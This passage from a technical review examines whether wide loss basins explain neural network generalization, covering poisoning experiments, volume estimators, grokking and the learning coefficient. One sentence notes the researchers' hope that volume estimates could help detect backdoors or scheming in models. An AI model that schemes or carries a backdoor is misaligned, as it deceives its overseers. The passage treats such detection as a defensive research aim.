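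In two dimensions, the unit ball is a disc of area π. For a circular basin of radius 3, every distance from the center to the edge is 3, so the method gives the correct area, π · 3² ≈ 28.3. When two networks have the same architecture, the unit ball's volume cancels out, so the comparison depends only on the averages of rⁿ.

Huang and colleagues ran their main test on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs used for digit recognition. The dataset's 531,000 extra images served as the poison set. An ordinary network and a poisoned one had the same architecture, starting weights and training settings apart from the poison factor. Both reached 100% training accuracy, but the ordinary network scored 97.1% on the test set and the poisoned one 28.2%. The basins around good minima were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones. Varying the poison factor also produced networks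 of intermediate quality, and the distances shrank steadily as test accuracy fell.

A factor of 10^10,000 corresponds to a fairly small difference in width. Huang and colleagues give 269,722 weights for the network they call ResNet-18 in a CIFAR-10 experiment, and use the same name for their SVHN network. If the two are the same size, the difference in radius is

10^(10,000/269,722) ≈ 1.09

or about 9%. The standard ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and for a network of that size the difference would be only 0.2%.

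The 9% is also, in effect, a difference between the longest distances found around the two minima, not between typical distances. In 269,722 dimensions, if the basin extends 1% further in one direction than in another, the first direction contributes about 10^1,166 times as much to the average of rⁿ. The average therefore depends almost entirely on the longest of the 3,000 distances.

### Why the estimate is too small

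In theory this estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over infinitely many repetitions would equal the true volume. But Scherlis and Belrose showed that any single estimate is almost certain to be far too small, often by millions of orders of magnitude.

The reason is easiest to see for a basin shaped like an ellipsoid, with half-widths R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ along its axes. Its volume is the same as that of a ball whose radius is the geometric mean of the half-widths. A random direction, however, has a small component along every axis, and the distance r to the edge satisfies

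1/r² = Σ uᵢ²/Rᵢ² ≈ the average of 1/Rᵢ²

where uᵢ is the component along axis i. The short axes dominate this average. Suppose half the axes have half-width 1 and the other half have half-width 10. Nearly every random direction then reaches the edge at about 1.41, while the geometric mean is 3.16. In 1,000 dimensions, the estimate is too small by a factor of about 10^352. Directions that happen to line up with the long axes would correct it, but they are so rare that no realistic sample includes one.

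The probability of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m, so each estimate is a safe lower bound. Of two estimates of the same volume, the larger is almost always more accurate.

Comparing two lower bounds is less safe, because the estimator underestimates the volume of basins with very unequal axes. It would rank a second basin with half-width 1.5 in every direction above the uneven basin, since 1.5 is more than 1.41, although in 1,000 dimensions the uneven basin is about 10^324 times larger. An estimated difference between good and bad minima could therefore come from their shapes as well as their sizes.

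For poisoned networks, this bias may work against the reported result. In the small MNIST experiment described earlier, curvature fell off quickly from one direction to the next with true labels and barely fell at all with random ones. If ordinary and poisoned networks differ in the same way, the estimator undershoots more for the ordinary network, and the true gap is wider than the measured one. This is a guess based on a different experiment that used tiny networks.

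### Sampling the flat directions more often

Scherlis and Belrose reduced the error by choosing directions that favour the flat part of the landscape. They still draw a random unit vector u, but then multiply it by a matrix P that stretches it along the directions they expect to be flat. This gives a vector v = Pu. They measure the distance r to the edge of the basin along v, and replace rⁿ in the average by

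rⁿ / |v|ⁿ

The division corrects for favouring some directions over others. The matrix P must have determinant 1, so that it changes the basin's shape without changing its volume. In the ellipsoid example, the ideal P stretches vectors ten times as much along the long axes as along the short ones. The basin is then a ball in the new coordinates, so every direction gives the exact volume.

This technique is called preconditioning. For a quadratic basin, the ideal matrix is proportional to the inverse square root of the Hessian, but finding that for a large network takes far too much computation. Scherlis and Belrose instead used the running average of each weight's squared gradient that Adam, a popular optimizer related to SGD, maintains. Weights with small squared gradients can usually move a long way without much effect.

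They compared several choices on a network of 4,810 weights trained to recognize handwritten digits. One based on Adam and two based on the Hessian's diagonal gave much larger, and therefore better, estimates than plain random directions. To their surprise, the full Hessian hardly helped. They suggest that the basin may not extend furthest in the directions that are flattest at the minimum.

Preconditioning chooses directions by a method that might suit one network better than another, so Scherlis and Belrose report estimates both with and without preconditioning.

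### Counting networks that behave alike

They also redefined the basin as the region around the trained weights where the network's predictions stay nearly the same, rather than where the training loss stays below a cutoff. They measured the change in predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. In most of their experiments, the cutoff was an average divergence of 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

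This definition needs no labels, and it works for networks that are still in training and not yet at a minimum. When a network is almost certain of the correct label on every image, the definition nearly matches the usual one, because the divergence almost equals the shifted network's training loss. The two definitions differ on images that the network gets wrong, because a shifted network stays inside the region only if it makes the same mistakes.

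The figure given earlier for Pythia 31M, a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000, comes from this method. It amounts to about 39 bits for each of the model's 31 million weights, although computers normally store a weight in 32 bits or fewer. Describing the network shouldn't take more bits than writing down its weights, so either the estimated volume is still much too small or the distribution of starting weights is an inefficient code for trained ones. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

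The poisoning test used a ConvNeXt image classifier with 3.4 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10 once normally and once with Huang and colleagues' extra term. At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume, whether or not the estimate used preconditioning. Without preconditioning, the estimate for the normal network depended almost entirely on one unusually long direction, which shows that this method can be fragile. The preconditioned estimates varied less.

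Scherlis and Belrose made this comparison on 1,024 images that neither network had seen, and repeated it on the clean part of the training data. The comparison on training data matters more for the protection argument, because both networks classify those images correctly and someone who saw only their answers could not tell the networks apart. They hope volume estimates might eventually help detect backdoors or scheming in the same way.

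Between 0.00001 and 0.01 nats, the choice of cutoff hardly changed the ratio of the two networks' volumes. Each estimated volume grew roughly as the cutoff to the power n/2, as it would in a quadratic basin, and n is the same for both networks. At 0.000001 nats, the poisoned network's estimated volume collapsed, but the researchers traced this to rounding errors.

The poisoned network had the larger volume for most of the first 30,000 steps and the smaller one afterwards. Scherlis and Belrose explain that the extra term initially hindered the network's learning. It did worse on the training, validation and poison sets, and because it had learned less, it had lost less volume. At around step 30,000, its losses on the validation and poison sets diverged sharply as it began to overfit, and its volume dropped below that of the normal network.

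Volume therefore isn't a general measure of a network's quality. An untrained network has a large volume, and learning anything, including the intended rule, tends to reduce it. Comparing two networks' volumes is informative about bad solutions only when both networks fit the training data about equally well, and early in this experiment they did not yet.

Scherlis and Belrose take the smaller volumes of overfit networks as a sign that their estimates at least correlate with true volume. This is a reasonable check on the method if we already expect overfit networks to have smaller basins, but then the same measurement can't fully count as new evidence for that expectation.

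### Other versions of the experiment

Fan and colleagues poisoned the training data more simply, by adding wrongly labelled examples. They trained on all the data with the ordinary loss, then measured each basin on only the original, correctly labelled examples. They did this for the swiss roll, 6,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each network they used 500 random directions, each scaled to the size of the weights.

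Poisoned networks generally had much smaller basins. Adding poisoned examples equal to about 3% of the original data (some 180 images for MNIST) was enough to shrink the basin noticeably. The exceptions were on CIFAR-10, where a small amount of poison did not reduce the volume for some random seeds. Fan and colleagues attribute this to numerical error and the network's low accuracy. Their basic CIFAR-10 network reached only 52.8% test accuracy even when trained on all the data, so the unpoisoned solution trained on 5,000 images was already poor. Some seeds also gave identical volumes, probably because the measurement was too coarse to separate them.

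Wu and colleagues ran an earlier version of the experiment. They trained on a small part of the training data and gave wrong labels to the rest, which they called the attack set. They then estimated volume from the Hessian. For small networks of 3,781 weights, trained on 512 images, they summed the logarithms of the largest eigenvalues. For a network with about half a million weights, trained on 10,000 images, they estimated the square root of the sum of all squared eigenvalues. Both measures were higher for the solutions that generalized badly, but both depend mostly on the steepest directions, so they are weak evidence about volume. Wu and colleagues called the Hessian a rough guide to volume and found that their eigenvalue measure could hardly distinguish between minima of similar quality.

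By contrast, Neyshabur and colleagues (mentioned in the previous section) found that worst-case sharpness predicted test error poorly among networks that all fitted the same correctly labelled images. The size of the weights predicted it better, as did sharpness combined with the size of the weights. The volume experiments may succeed where this one failed because they average over many directions, or because most of them adjust for the size of the weights. Neither difference explains the disagreement with Wu and colleagues, whose measures also depend mainly on the steepest directions and make no such adjustment. In all the experiments, the worse solution takes up less room by at least one reasonable measure, but not all of them found it to be sharper.

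### The cost of the extra demands

A poisoned network must give correct answers on the training images and wrong answers on others that look just like them, so it has to store extra information to tell the two sets apart. On the description-length account, storing this information requires more precise weights, so the network should sit in a smaller basin than an ordinary one.

The size of the gap is also unsurprising, because it corresponds to a modest amount of memorized information. A factor of 10^10,000 is about 33,000 bits. SVHN has about 73,000 training images, so the measured gap is less than half a bit per image, while storing an arbitrary digit label takes 3.3 bits. The true gap may be larger, since 10,000 orders of magnitude was a minimum and the estimator is crude.

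The definitions used by Huang and colleagues and Fan and colleagues did not guarantee that poisoned networks would have small basins. Both groups measured single basins using the training loss alone, so a poisoned network with shifted weights still counted as inside the basin if it stopped failing on the poison set, provided that it still fitted the training set. The experiments therefore show that small changes to a poisoned network's weights can break its fit to the training data. The total volume of all poisoned solutions, however, cannot be larger than that of all solutions that fit the training set, because the poisoned solutions are a subset of them.

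Fan and colleagues found that adding correctly labelled data nearly always shrinks basins too, although their results suggest that the same amount of wrongly labelled data shrinks them more. Some of the difference in basin size between ordinary and poisoned networks must therefore come from the poisoned network having fitted more examples, whatever their labels. It would be fairer to compare the poisoned network with one trained on equally many extra examples, all labelled correctly.

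Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, found a similar effect with no wrong labels. They trained networks with 2,461 weights to distinguish two classes among 512 shrunken MNIST images. Some pairs of digits form well-separated groups, while others are interwoven, so that an image's nearest neighbours often belong to the other class. For each trained network, they estimated how much low-loss volume lies at each distance from it. They used a sampling method that gradually concentrates on low-loss weights, instead of sampling random directions, because such weights may be very rare at any given distance.

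Low-loss volume fell more in the region close to the trained network when the classes were more interwoven. Further out, it changed at nearly the same rate for all the tasks. Flipping labels at random made the inner drop larger. These results suggest that a small basin is a sign of a complicated decision boundary, whether because the labels are wrong or because the classes are hard to tell apart. They also suggest that no single number fully describes how a basin narrows, because most of the narrowing happens within a limited range of distances. They don't test which solution training prefers, because each network had a different loss landscape.

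### Bad minima without poison

None of these experiments reached a bad minimum by training on the correct labels alone. Huang and colleagues tried 13 training methods on CIFAR-10, including two that did not use gradients, and all of them generalized far better than a linear model with a similar number of weights. They concluded that generalization depends mostly on the shape of the loss landscape and less on the training method.

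The starting point of training also matters. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, first trained networks on randomly labelled copies of the training images, with some pixels blanked out in each copy. They then trained the same networks on the true labels alone, with no poison set. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Every network in it ended with a training accuracy of at least 99.99%.

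| Training on the true labels | Test accuracy from random weights | Test accuracy after fitting random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| SGD with a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| SGD with momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| SGD with randomly cropped and flipped images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| SGD with the penalty and the altered images | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Plain SGD moved very little before ending in a bad minimum, although a far better one existed for the same data. The network moved a distance of 0.95 times the size of its final weights when it started from random weights, but only 0.21 times when it started from weights fitted to random labels, just far enough to correct its answers on the training images. When Liu and colleagues combined all three aids, the network moved much further and the effect of the bad start almost disappeared.

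Liu and colleagues did not measure basin volumes, but their result shows that volume alone does not determine which solution training finds. If training picked basins from anywhere in parameter space in proportion to their size, the starting point wouldn't matter. Plain SGD instead stopped at the first adequate solution near its starting point. An argument about random search therefore doesn't directly apply to a network whose starting weights come from earlier training on something else.

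*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) provides further evidence that such minima are sharp. Its experiments began at a minimum made in the same way as those of Liu and colleagues, with zero training loss and 48% test accuracy. Ordinary SGD would never leave this minimum, because every batch has a gradient of zero when the loss on each example is at its lowest. Adding random noise to the labels during training keeps the weights moving even there. The network then moved to a flatter minimum, and its test accuracy rose to within 1% of that of a normally trained network.

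### Arbitrary failures and loopholes

Poisoning a network and starting it from random labels both produce failures without any pattern. No single rule produces all the wrong answers, so the network has to memorize many examples individually. The islands in the swiss roll plots show this memorization.

A network that relies on a shortcut, such as detecting grass instead of cows, needs no such records. Its decision boundary may also lie far from the training points, because grass might separate the training photographs more cleanly than the shape of a cow does. Huang and colleagues themselves built a toy task in which the simple circular boundary had to pass very close to the training points, and SGD instead found a more contorted boundary with more room around it.

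The poisoned networks also fitted the training set no better than ordinary networks did, and producing them required a second objective. An exploit that earns a higher reward than the intended behaviour does not require one. The finding that arbitrary failures occupy little volume is no reason to expect the same of an exploit that follows one simple rule.

The same method could test a coherent alternative rule, such as detecting grass instead of cows. Researchers could train one network on photographs in which every cow stands on grass, and another on the same photographs plus a poison set that follows the grass rule, with cows on beaches labelled "no cow" and empty meadows labelled "cow". They could then compare the sharpness of the two minima on the original photographs, which the cow rule and the grass rule fit equally well.

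## Generalizing solutions that measure sharper: larger datasets and modular arithmetic

Even correctly labelled examples shrink basins, so a network that generalizes better because it was trained on more data may have a smaller basin than one trained on less. Fan and colleagues tested this with training sets of very different sizes.

### More data, smaller basins

They trained networks on subsets of MNIST from 60 images to all 60,000, then compared the networks in the loss landscape of the 60-image subset, which every network fitted almost perfectly. They measured the basins as in their poisoning experiments, with 500 random directions scaled to the weights and a loss cutoff of 0.1. They averaged the results over ten seeds, which varied the starting weights and the choice of images. For CIFAR-10, the smallest subset had 50 images.

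The networks trained on the smallest subset had the largest basins and the worst test accuracy. On MNIST, a simple fully connected network scored 67.5% after training on 60 images and 97.7% after training on 60,000. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 19.7% and 52.8%.

In these landscapes, a much better solution fits the same data but has a smaller basin, and training on the small subset never reaches it. If basin volume influences which solution training reaches, it favors the worse one here, which reverses the protection argument.

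The result doesn't depend on a few unusually long directions. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, random shifts went further from the small-data networks than any went from the full-data networks. The trend also held when Fan and colleagues used only 50 directions, a lower loss cutoff, convolutional networks, plain SGD, or unscaled directions. But all these checks use random straight lines, which rarely line up with the flattest directions of an uneven basin. They are convincing evidence that the full-data networks are steeper in a typical direction, but weaker evidence that their basins have less volume.

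### A power law and its exceptions

On the image datasets, at every size, the network trained on that amount of data had the largest basin in that dataset's loss landscape. Networks trained on less data did not fit that dataset, and networks trained on more had narrower basins.

Fan and colleagues also measured each network in the landscape of its own training set. The longest distance r to the edge of the basin shrank as a power of the number of examples D:

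r ∝ D^α

The table gives their values of α. The third column follows from α because each full dataset is 1,000 times larger than the smallest subset.

| Network and dataset | α | Radius left after a 1,000-fold increase in data | Test accuracy with 0.1% of the data | Test accuracy with all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | −0.18 | 28% | 67.5% | 97.7% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | −0.09 | 55% | 70.5% | 99.1% |
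| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | −0.34 | 10% | 19.7% | 52.8% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | −0.23 | 20% | 23.0% | 75.5% |
| Fully connected, Fashion MNIST | −0.37 | 8% | 63.9% | 88.2% |

The radius shrank less for convolutional networks, which suit images better. Fan and colleagues suggest that for a well-suited network, the loss landscape of a small sample already resembles that of the full dataset, so adding data changes it less.

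These volumes can be converted into bits, as the description-length account does, but the result depends heavily on how the basins are measured. The fully connected MNIST network has about 235,000 weights, so shrinking its basin's radius to 28% divides the volume by about 10^129,000, or 430,000 bits. Writing out all 60,000 labels would take only 200,000 bits. The 430,000 figure drops to about 200,000 if the directions are not scaled to the weights, and rises to about 620,000 if the loss cutoff is 0.01. The ordering of the basins is robust to these choices.

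Results for the swiss roll and addition modulo 97 matched the image results only for small datasets. With more data, the trained network's basin was sometimes smaller than the basins of networks trained on still more examples. Basin size did not follow a power law, and random seeds made about as much difference as dataset size. For the swiss roll, the choice of cutoff could reverse the order of basin sizes.

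Fan and colleagues attribute these exceptions to the number of small basins, which may make up for their small size. This may be right, but it makes the volume hypothesis hard to refute by measuring single basins. A defender can count it as support when training ends in a large basin, and can say that there are many like it when training ends in a small one.

### What the size of a basin reflects

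Extra examples shrink basins whether their labels are right or wrong, so basin volume seems to reflect how much a network has encoded rather than whether the network's solution is correct. Wrong labels probably shrink basins more because the network has to store each one as an exception.

Bae and Jeong ran a test that keeps the number of examples fixed. Besides the MNIST tasks described earlier, they scattered 512 points over a square, labelled half of them +1 and half −1, and swapped labels between points until those with the same label clustered to a chosen degree. They made 60 datasets at each of 18 degrees of clustering. As with the interwoven digits, low-loss volume fell more steeply close to the trained network when the labels were more mixed, even though the labels followed no underlying rule to which any of them could be an exception.

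Yet a network's basin volume also depends on the dataset used to measure it, because it reflects how precisely the weights must be set to keep the average loss low on that dataset. Fan and colleagues kept a network's weights fixed and measured its basin on different datasets. The basin nearly always shrank as they added data, presumably because a larger dataset tests more of what the network has learned. An exception was a network trained on MNIST images in which some digits were much more common than others. Its basin was smaller on a small, balanced sample than on the larger, unbalanced one. The loss is an average over examples, so if a common class is easy to get right, the loss can stay low despite errors on the rest.

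The flat minima hypothesis fits the results better when the training set stays the same. SAM found larger basins than ordinary training, and its networks were slightly more accurate (67.8% against 67.5% on the smallest MNIST subset, and 97.8% against 97.7% on the full set). The largest gains came on the swiss roll with few examples. Smaller batches also led to larger basins and better accuracy, in line with the results of Keskar and colleagues. When only the starting weights varied, the relation between basin size and accuracy was noisy and differed between tasks.

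Networks with larger basins tended to generalize better than others that fitted the same examples. When the networks being compared had fitted different numbers of examples, those with smaller basins tended to generalize better. The description-length account allows for both results, because a shorter description of the same data is better, but a description that covers more data has to be longer.

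This is a problem for the protection argument whenever the intended rule covers more than the training data require. Like the network trained on 60,000 images and measured on 60, a network that has learned such a rule contains more than it needs to fit the data, so it may well have the smaller basin.

### Grokking

Modular addition gives the remainder when a sum is divided by a fixed number p. With p = 97, for example, 60 + 50 gives 13. There are 97² = 9,409 such problems, and researchers train a network on some of them and test it on the rest. The network often fits its training problems quickly while scoring near chance on the others. Much later, with the training loss almost unchanged, its test accuracy climbs to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed learning grokking. By then, the network has a general method that represents numbers as positions on circles.

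In grokking, a single training run goes from memorizing the training problems to learning the rule. Both solutions fit the same problems, so they lie in the same loss landscape, and studies can compare them without changing any labels.

Fan and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on about a third of the problems. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, its training loss hardly changed, but its test accuracy rose dramatically and its basin shrank greatly. The basin shrank steadily, even while test accuracy stood still. The same happened with 30% and 31% of the problems, although generalization took longer. Training MNIST networks for longer barely changed their basin volume or accuracy.

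They conclude that the network leaves a large memorizing basin and descends into a narrow valley where it generalizes. In their view, the rule is a simple algorithm, but the weights that implement it must be precise. Several other studies of grokking found the opposite trend using different measures.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, describes a minimum by how quickly the low-loss region around it shrinks as the permitted loss falls. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, weighted by a prior distribution over weights. For small ε,

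V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m − 1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number that matters less. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Halving ε divides the volume by about 2^λ, so each halving of the permitted loss costs about λ extra bits of precision. If the loss curves quadratically in all n directions, λ is n/2. Directions in which the weights can move freely add nothing.

A comment under the post *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* gives the example of a single weight w with loss w^(2k), where the learning coefficient λ is 1/(2k). The coefficient is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴, which has a broader minimum. The second derivative at the minimum is zero for every k above 1, so the Hessian there is the same for w⁴ and w^100. The coefficient also stays the same under the layer rescaling that changes raw sharpness.

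With enough data, Bayesian learning gives more probability to solutions with a smaller λ than to equally accurate solutions with a larger one. This is a theorem about Bayesian probabilities, which SGD may not follow. Researchers estimate λ by running a noisy version of training that stays near the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, compared networks that had learned to add modulo p with networks that had memorized a table of random answers. The estimated learning coefficient was about 8p for the adding networks and, for p up to 25, close to 0.8p² plus a constant for the memorizing ones. The networks trained on 80% of each table, so 0.8p² is the number of answers to memorize.

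This strongly supports the idea that storing a list takes more precision than storing a rule, but the random tables have different loss landscapes from real addition. Panickssery and Vaintrob also tracked the coefficient while networks trained on real addition. It closely followed the test loss, even though they computed it from training data alone.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) did the same on a larger scale, with 100 runs of a one-hidden-layer network learning addition modulo 53. The coefficient rose to a peak while the network was memorizing, then fell as test accuracy climbed. The trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues, rose and fell in the same way. After accuracy levelled off, the coefficient kept falling while the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues think that weight decay was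 then simplifying the network further while making the loss steeper in the directions that still mattered.

They also derived formulas for λ, but these do not explain the fall, so the evidence for it comes from the measurements. For a network with K hidden units, the memorizing solution's coefficient lies between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK, and the generalizing solution's is ½K(3p − 1). With p = 53 and K = 1,024, as in the main experiment, the memorizing coefficient is between about 2,800 and 27,000, and the generalizing coefficient is about 81,000. This ordering is the opposite of the measured one. One reason is that the memorizing formula treats the first layer as fixed and counts only the output weights. The generalizing formula also assumes that all 1,024 units do distinct work. If only 35 did, the result would be lower than the whole memorizing range.

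### Total volume

In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) used a density-of-states method from physics to measure the volume of weight settings with a given training loss and test accuracy. They trained a one-layer transformer on half of the addition problems modulo 67. At low training loss, volume was largest at a high test accuracy and far smaller for the memorizing networks that ordinary training passed through. Volume rose from the memorizing region to the generalizing one with no dip in between.

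The network nevertheless memorized first. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a liquid that cools too fast to form crystals and becomes a glass, which then slowly relaxes into a more stable state. On this view, total volume may predict which solution training reaches if it runs long enough, but not which one it reaches first.

They found the same pattern for x² + y. For x³ + xy² + y, which the network could not learn, the settings with the most volume did not generalize either. So large volume favoured generalization only where the network could learn the rule.

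These results are compatible with those of Fan and colleagues if there are many ways to implement the rule, each in a narrow basin. The total volume also depends on how far the weights may range, and Zhang and colleagues had to limit that range to keep the volume finite. When they instead fixed the overall size of the weights, the gap between ordinary training and the largest-volume settings narrowed but did not close.

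*How to explain grokking* (2024) proposes a similar theory, in which memorizing solutions lie in narrow ravines and generalizing solutions lie in a wide valley. In this theory, each new training example shrinks the volume of the memorizing region by about the same factor, so the time to generalize falls exponentially as the training set grows. This fits the longer delays that Fan and colleagues saw with fewer examples. But the theory's formula for that time depends on a transition region, or bottleneck, between the ravines and the valley, and Zhang and colleagues found none.

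### Relative flatness and weight decay

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic and measured relative flatness in the last layer of weights. If w_s is the row of weights for output s, and H_ss′ is the block of the Hessian for rows s and s′, the measure is

κ = Σ ⟨w_s, w_s′⟩ · Tr(H_ss′)

summed over all pairs of rows. It multiplies curvature by the size of the weights, and despite the name, a lower value means a flatter solution. It stayed high while the network memorized and dropped sharply as the network began to generalize.

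To test whether flatness was a cause of generalization, they trained image classifiers with an extra term that rewarded sharpness. Validation accuracy stayed around 60% on CIFAR-10, compared with 78% at best, and was 38% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 43%. When they removed the term partway through training, accuracy recovered and κ fell, dropping from about 2,210 to 1.9 on CIFAR-10.

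This shows that pushing a network toward sharpness can hurt its performance, but not that generalization requires flatness. A network that scores 60% on ten classes, or 38% on a hundred, still generalizes far better than chance. Han and colleagues also note that the extra term works only while the network is uncertain, so it interferes with fitting the data. They used standard regularization to help the networks recover.

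The measure itself also depends on how confident a network is. Han and colleagues prove an upper bound on κ for networks whose last-layer features have collapsed to one evenly spaced point per class. With k classes, features at distance M from their common center, and last-layer weights of scale λ (not the learning coefficient), the bound for large λ is roughly

λ²k³M⁴ · e^(−λM²k/(k − 1))

With ten classes and M = 1, doubling λ from 10 to 20 lowers the bound from about 1.5 to 0.00009, even though the network gives the same answers and is only more confident in them. Some of the drop in κ during grokking could therefore come from rising confidence.

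Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, makes the same criticism and tests the causal claim directly. Harwani trained one- and two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and 113 with weight decay, SAM, both, or neither. SAM alone produced much flatter networks, but they went on memorizing. Weight decay alone led to grokking, and adding SAM made it happen up to four times sooner, measured in passes through the data. Because each SAM step computes two gradients, the speedup in total computation is only up to about twofold.

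In these runs, weight decay led the models to the rule, and flatness only sped up the change. But models can also learn the rule without weight decay. With an optimizer built by Zhang and colleagues, a model learned modular addition without it and with almost no memorizing phase, while the overall size of the weights grew to about 175. Harwani limits the claim about weight decay to AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay) and SAM.

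### How far the results can be reconciled

| Study | Network | Weight decay | Measure | Change as the network generalizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | One hidden layer | 0.01 (AdamW's default) | Volume reachable by straight lines, relative to the weights | Smaller |
| Cullen and colleagues | One hidden layer | 0.00001 | Local learning coefficient and Hessian trace | Flatter by both |
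| Zhang and colleagues | One-layer transformer | Not used in the volume estimate | Total volume at a given loss and accuracy | Larger |
| Han and colleagues | Two-layer transformer | 1.0 | Curvature of the last layer times the size of its weights | Flatter |

Some of the conflict comes from how sharpness is measured, as a small example from Harwani helps show. Each input is a string of d values, all +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. One network memorizes, using a separate hidden unit for each training example that responds only to that example. Another uses the rule and needs only four units, one for each combination of the first two values. Harwani proves that the two solutions have the same Hessian trace, and that the rule-based one has smaller weights once there are enough examples.

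Suppose there are ten values per input and 100 training examples, and each active unit outputs 1. The trace is then 12 for both networks, while the squared weights add up to 9,200 for the memorizing network and 16 for the other. The full set of eigenvalues follows from the same construction:

| | Memorizing network | Network with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 12 | 12 |
| Directions in which the loss curves | 100 | At most 36 |
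| Largest eigenvalue | 0.12 | At least 1 |
| Local learning coefficient | 50 | At most 18 |

The network with the rule is at least eight times sharper by its largest eigenvalue but much flatter by its learning coefficient, because it leaves many more directions free. Random straight lines would reach about equally far from both networks, since their typical length depends mainly on the trace. A network could therefore become steeper in a typical direction during grokking while its learning coefficient falls. This would explain how the basins measured by Fan and colleagues could shrink as the coefficient falls. Their measurements are of single basins, so they don't conflict with a larger total volume.

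It does not explain why Cullen and colleagues saw the trace fall too. Architecture is an unlikely reason, because both groups used networks with one hidden layer. The results do not follow the level of weight decay either. Cullen and colleagues and Han and colleagues both found flattening, and Fan and colleagues used a level between theirs, although the effect of a given level also depends on the optimizer and learning rate.

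The stage of training explains part of the difference. Cullen and colleagues found that the trace rose during memorization and again after test accuracy had levelled off, which is consistent with a shrinking basin. The two studies disagree only about the period in between, when test accuracy climbs.

Changes in the size of the weights might explain the disagreement during that period. Fan and colleagues measured distances relative to the weights, while Cullen and colleagues measured the trace in raw units. If the weights grew during the transition, the raw curvature could fall while the loss became more sensitive to shifts of a given size relative to the weights. If the weights shrank, as weight decay encourages, correcting for their size would make the disagreement worse. The disagreement might instead come from the scale of the measurements, since the trace describes the loss right at the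 trained weights, while the volume depends on the loss all the way to the cutoff.

Cullen and colleagues found that the final value of the learning coefficient grows in proportion to the width of the network, which means that wider networks learn solutions that need more precision. Panickssery and Vaintrob found that the coefficient grew much more slowly than network size and hardly depended on how many separate addition circuits a network had learned (four to seven at p = 53). If the same rule needs more precision in a wider network, the coefficient measures more than the rule's complexity.

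## Two-layer networks in which flat solutions can memorize

The grokking studies disagree partly because they measure flatness in different ways. One of these measures, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, limits where training can end for reasons unrelated to volume. For networks with one hidden layer, researchers have proved when this limit rules out memorizing and when it doesn't.

### The step size sets a limit on sharpness

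Gradient descent computes the gradient on the whole training set and moves the weights against it by an amount proportional to the step size η. Near a minimum w*, the gradient is approximately H(w − w*), where H is the Hessian, so one step gives

w_new − w* = (I − ηH)(w − w*)

Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. The distance grows unless this factor lies between −1 and 1, so gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if

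λ_max ≤ 2/η

With a step size of 0.1, the limit on the largest eigenvalue is 20. If the eigenvalue is 15, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by −0.5, so gradient descent overshoots but ends up half as far away. If it is 30, the factor is −2, and in ten steps a distance of 0.001 grows to more than 1. Cutting the step size to 0.01 raises the limit to 200, so gradient descent can settle at either minimum.

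*Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang et al., 2024) notes that the limit matters in practice. During training, the largest eigenvalue tends to rise to about 2/η and then hover there, which researchers call the edge of stability.

Unlike volume, the 2/η limit can keep training out of a minimum even if that minimum has the lowest loss. But it doesn't favor any of the minima that satisfy it over the others.

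The limit applies to raw sharpness. Rescaling can raise raw sharpness without bound, but it can't lower it indefinitely. In the earlier network with two weights, the largest eigenvalue at a minimum is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which is never below 4 when w₁w₂ = 1. With a step size above 0.5, gradient descent can't settle at any of these minima. The rescaling objection therefore doesn't apply to a proof that every setting of the weights that computes some function is sharp.

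### Noisy labels on a line

Qiao and colleagues proved a result of this kind for networks whose input is a single number. Each hidden neuron is a rectified linear unit that switches on at one point on the number line, so the network's output is made of straight pieces with a kink wherever a neuron switches on. They assumed squared loss and a constant step size, and allowed any number of neurons.

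Their theorem limits how much the output can bend. At any solution that satisfies the 2/η limit,

Σ |change in slope| · g ≤ 1/η − ½ + x_max √(2L)

The sum is over the kinks, and g weights each kink according to its position. The inputs lie between −x_max and x_max, where x_max is at least 1, and L is half the mean squared error on the training data.

A sharp kink requires a neuron with large weights. If that neuron is active on many examples, a small change in its weights alters the output on all of them, so the loss has high curvature.

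To fit noise, a function's slope has to change a lot. Suppose 101 inputs are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, and their labels alternate between +1 and −1. The spacing is 0.02, so the slope has to switch between 100 and −100 at each of the 99 inner points, and the sizes of these changes add up to 19,800. With 201 inputs the total is 79,600, about four times as much.

Qiao and colleagues proved that for evenly spaced inputs with purely random labels, the weighted total also grows as the square of the number of examples n. The largest eigenvalue must grow equally fast, so gradient descent can settle at an exact fit only if the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/n². With an ordinary step size, it therefore cannot settle at the memorizing solution, even though that solution has the lowest possible training loss.

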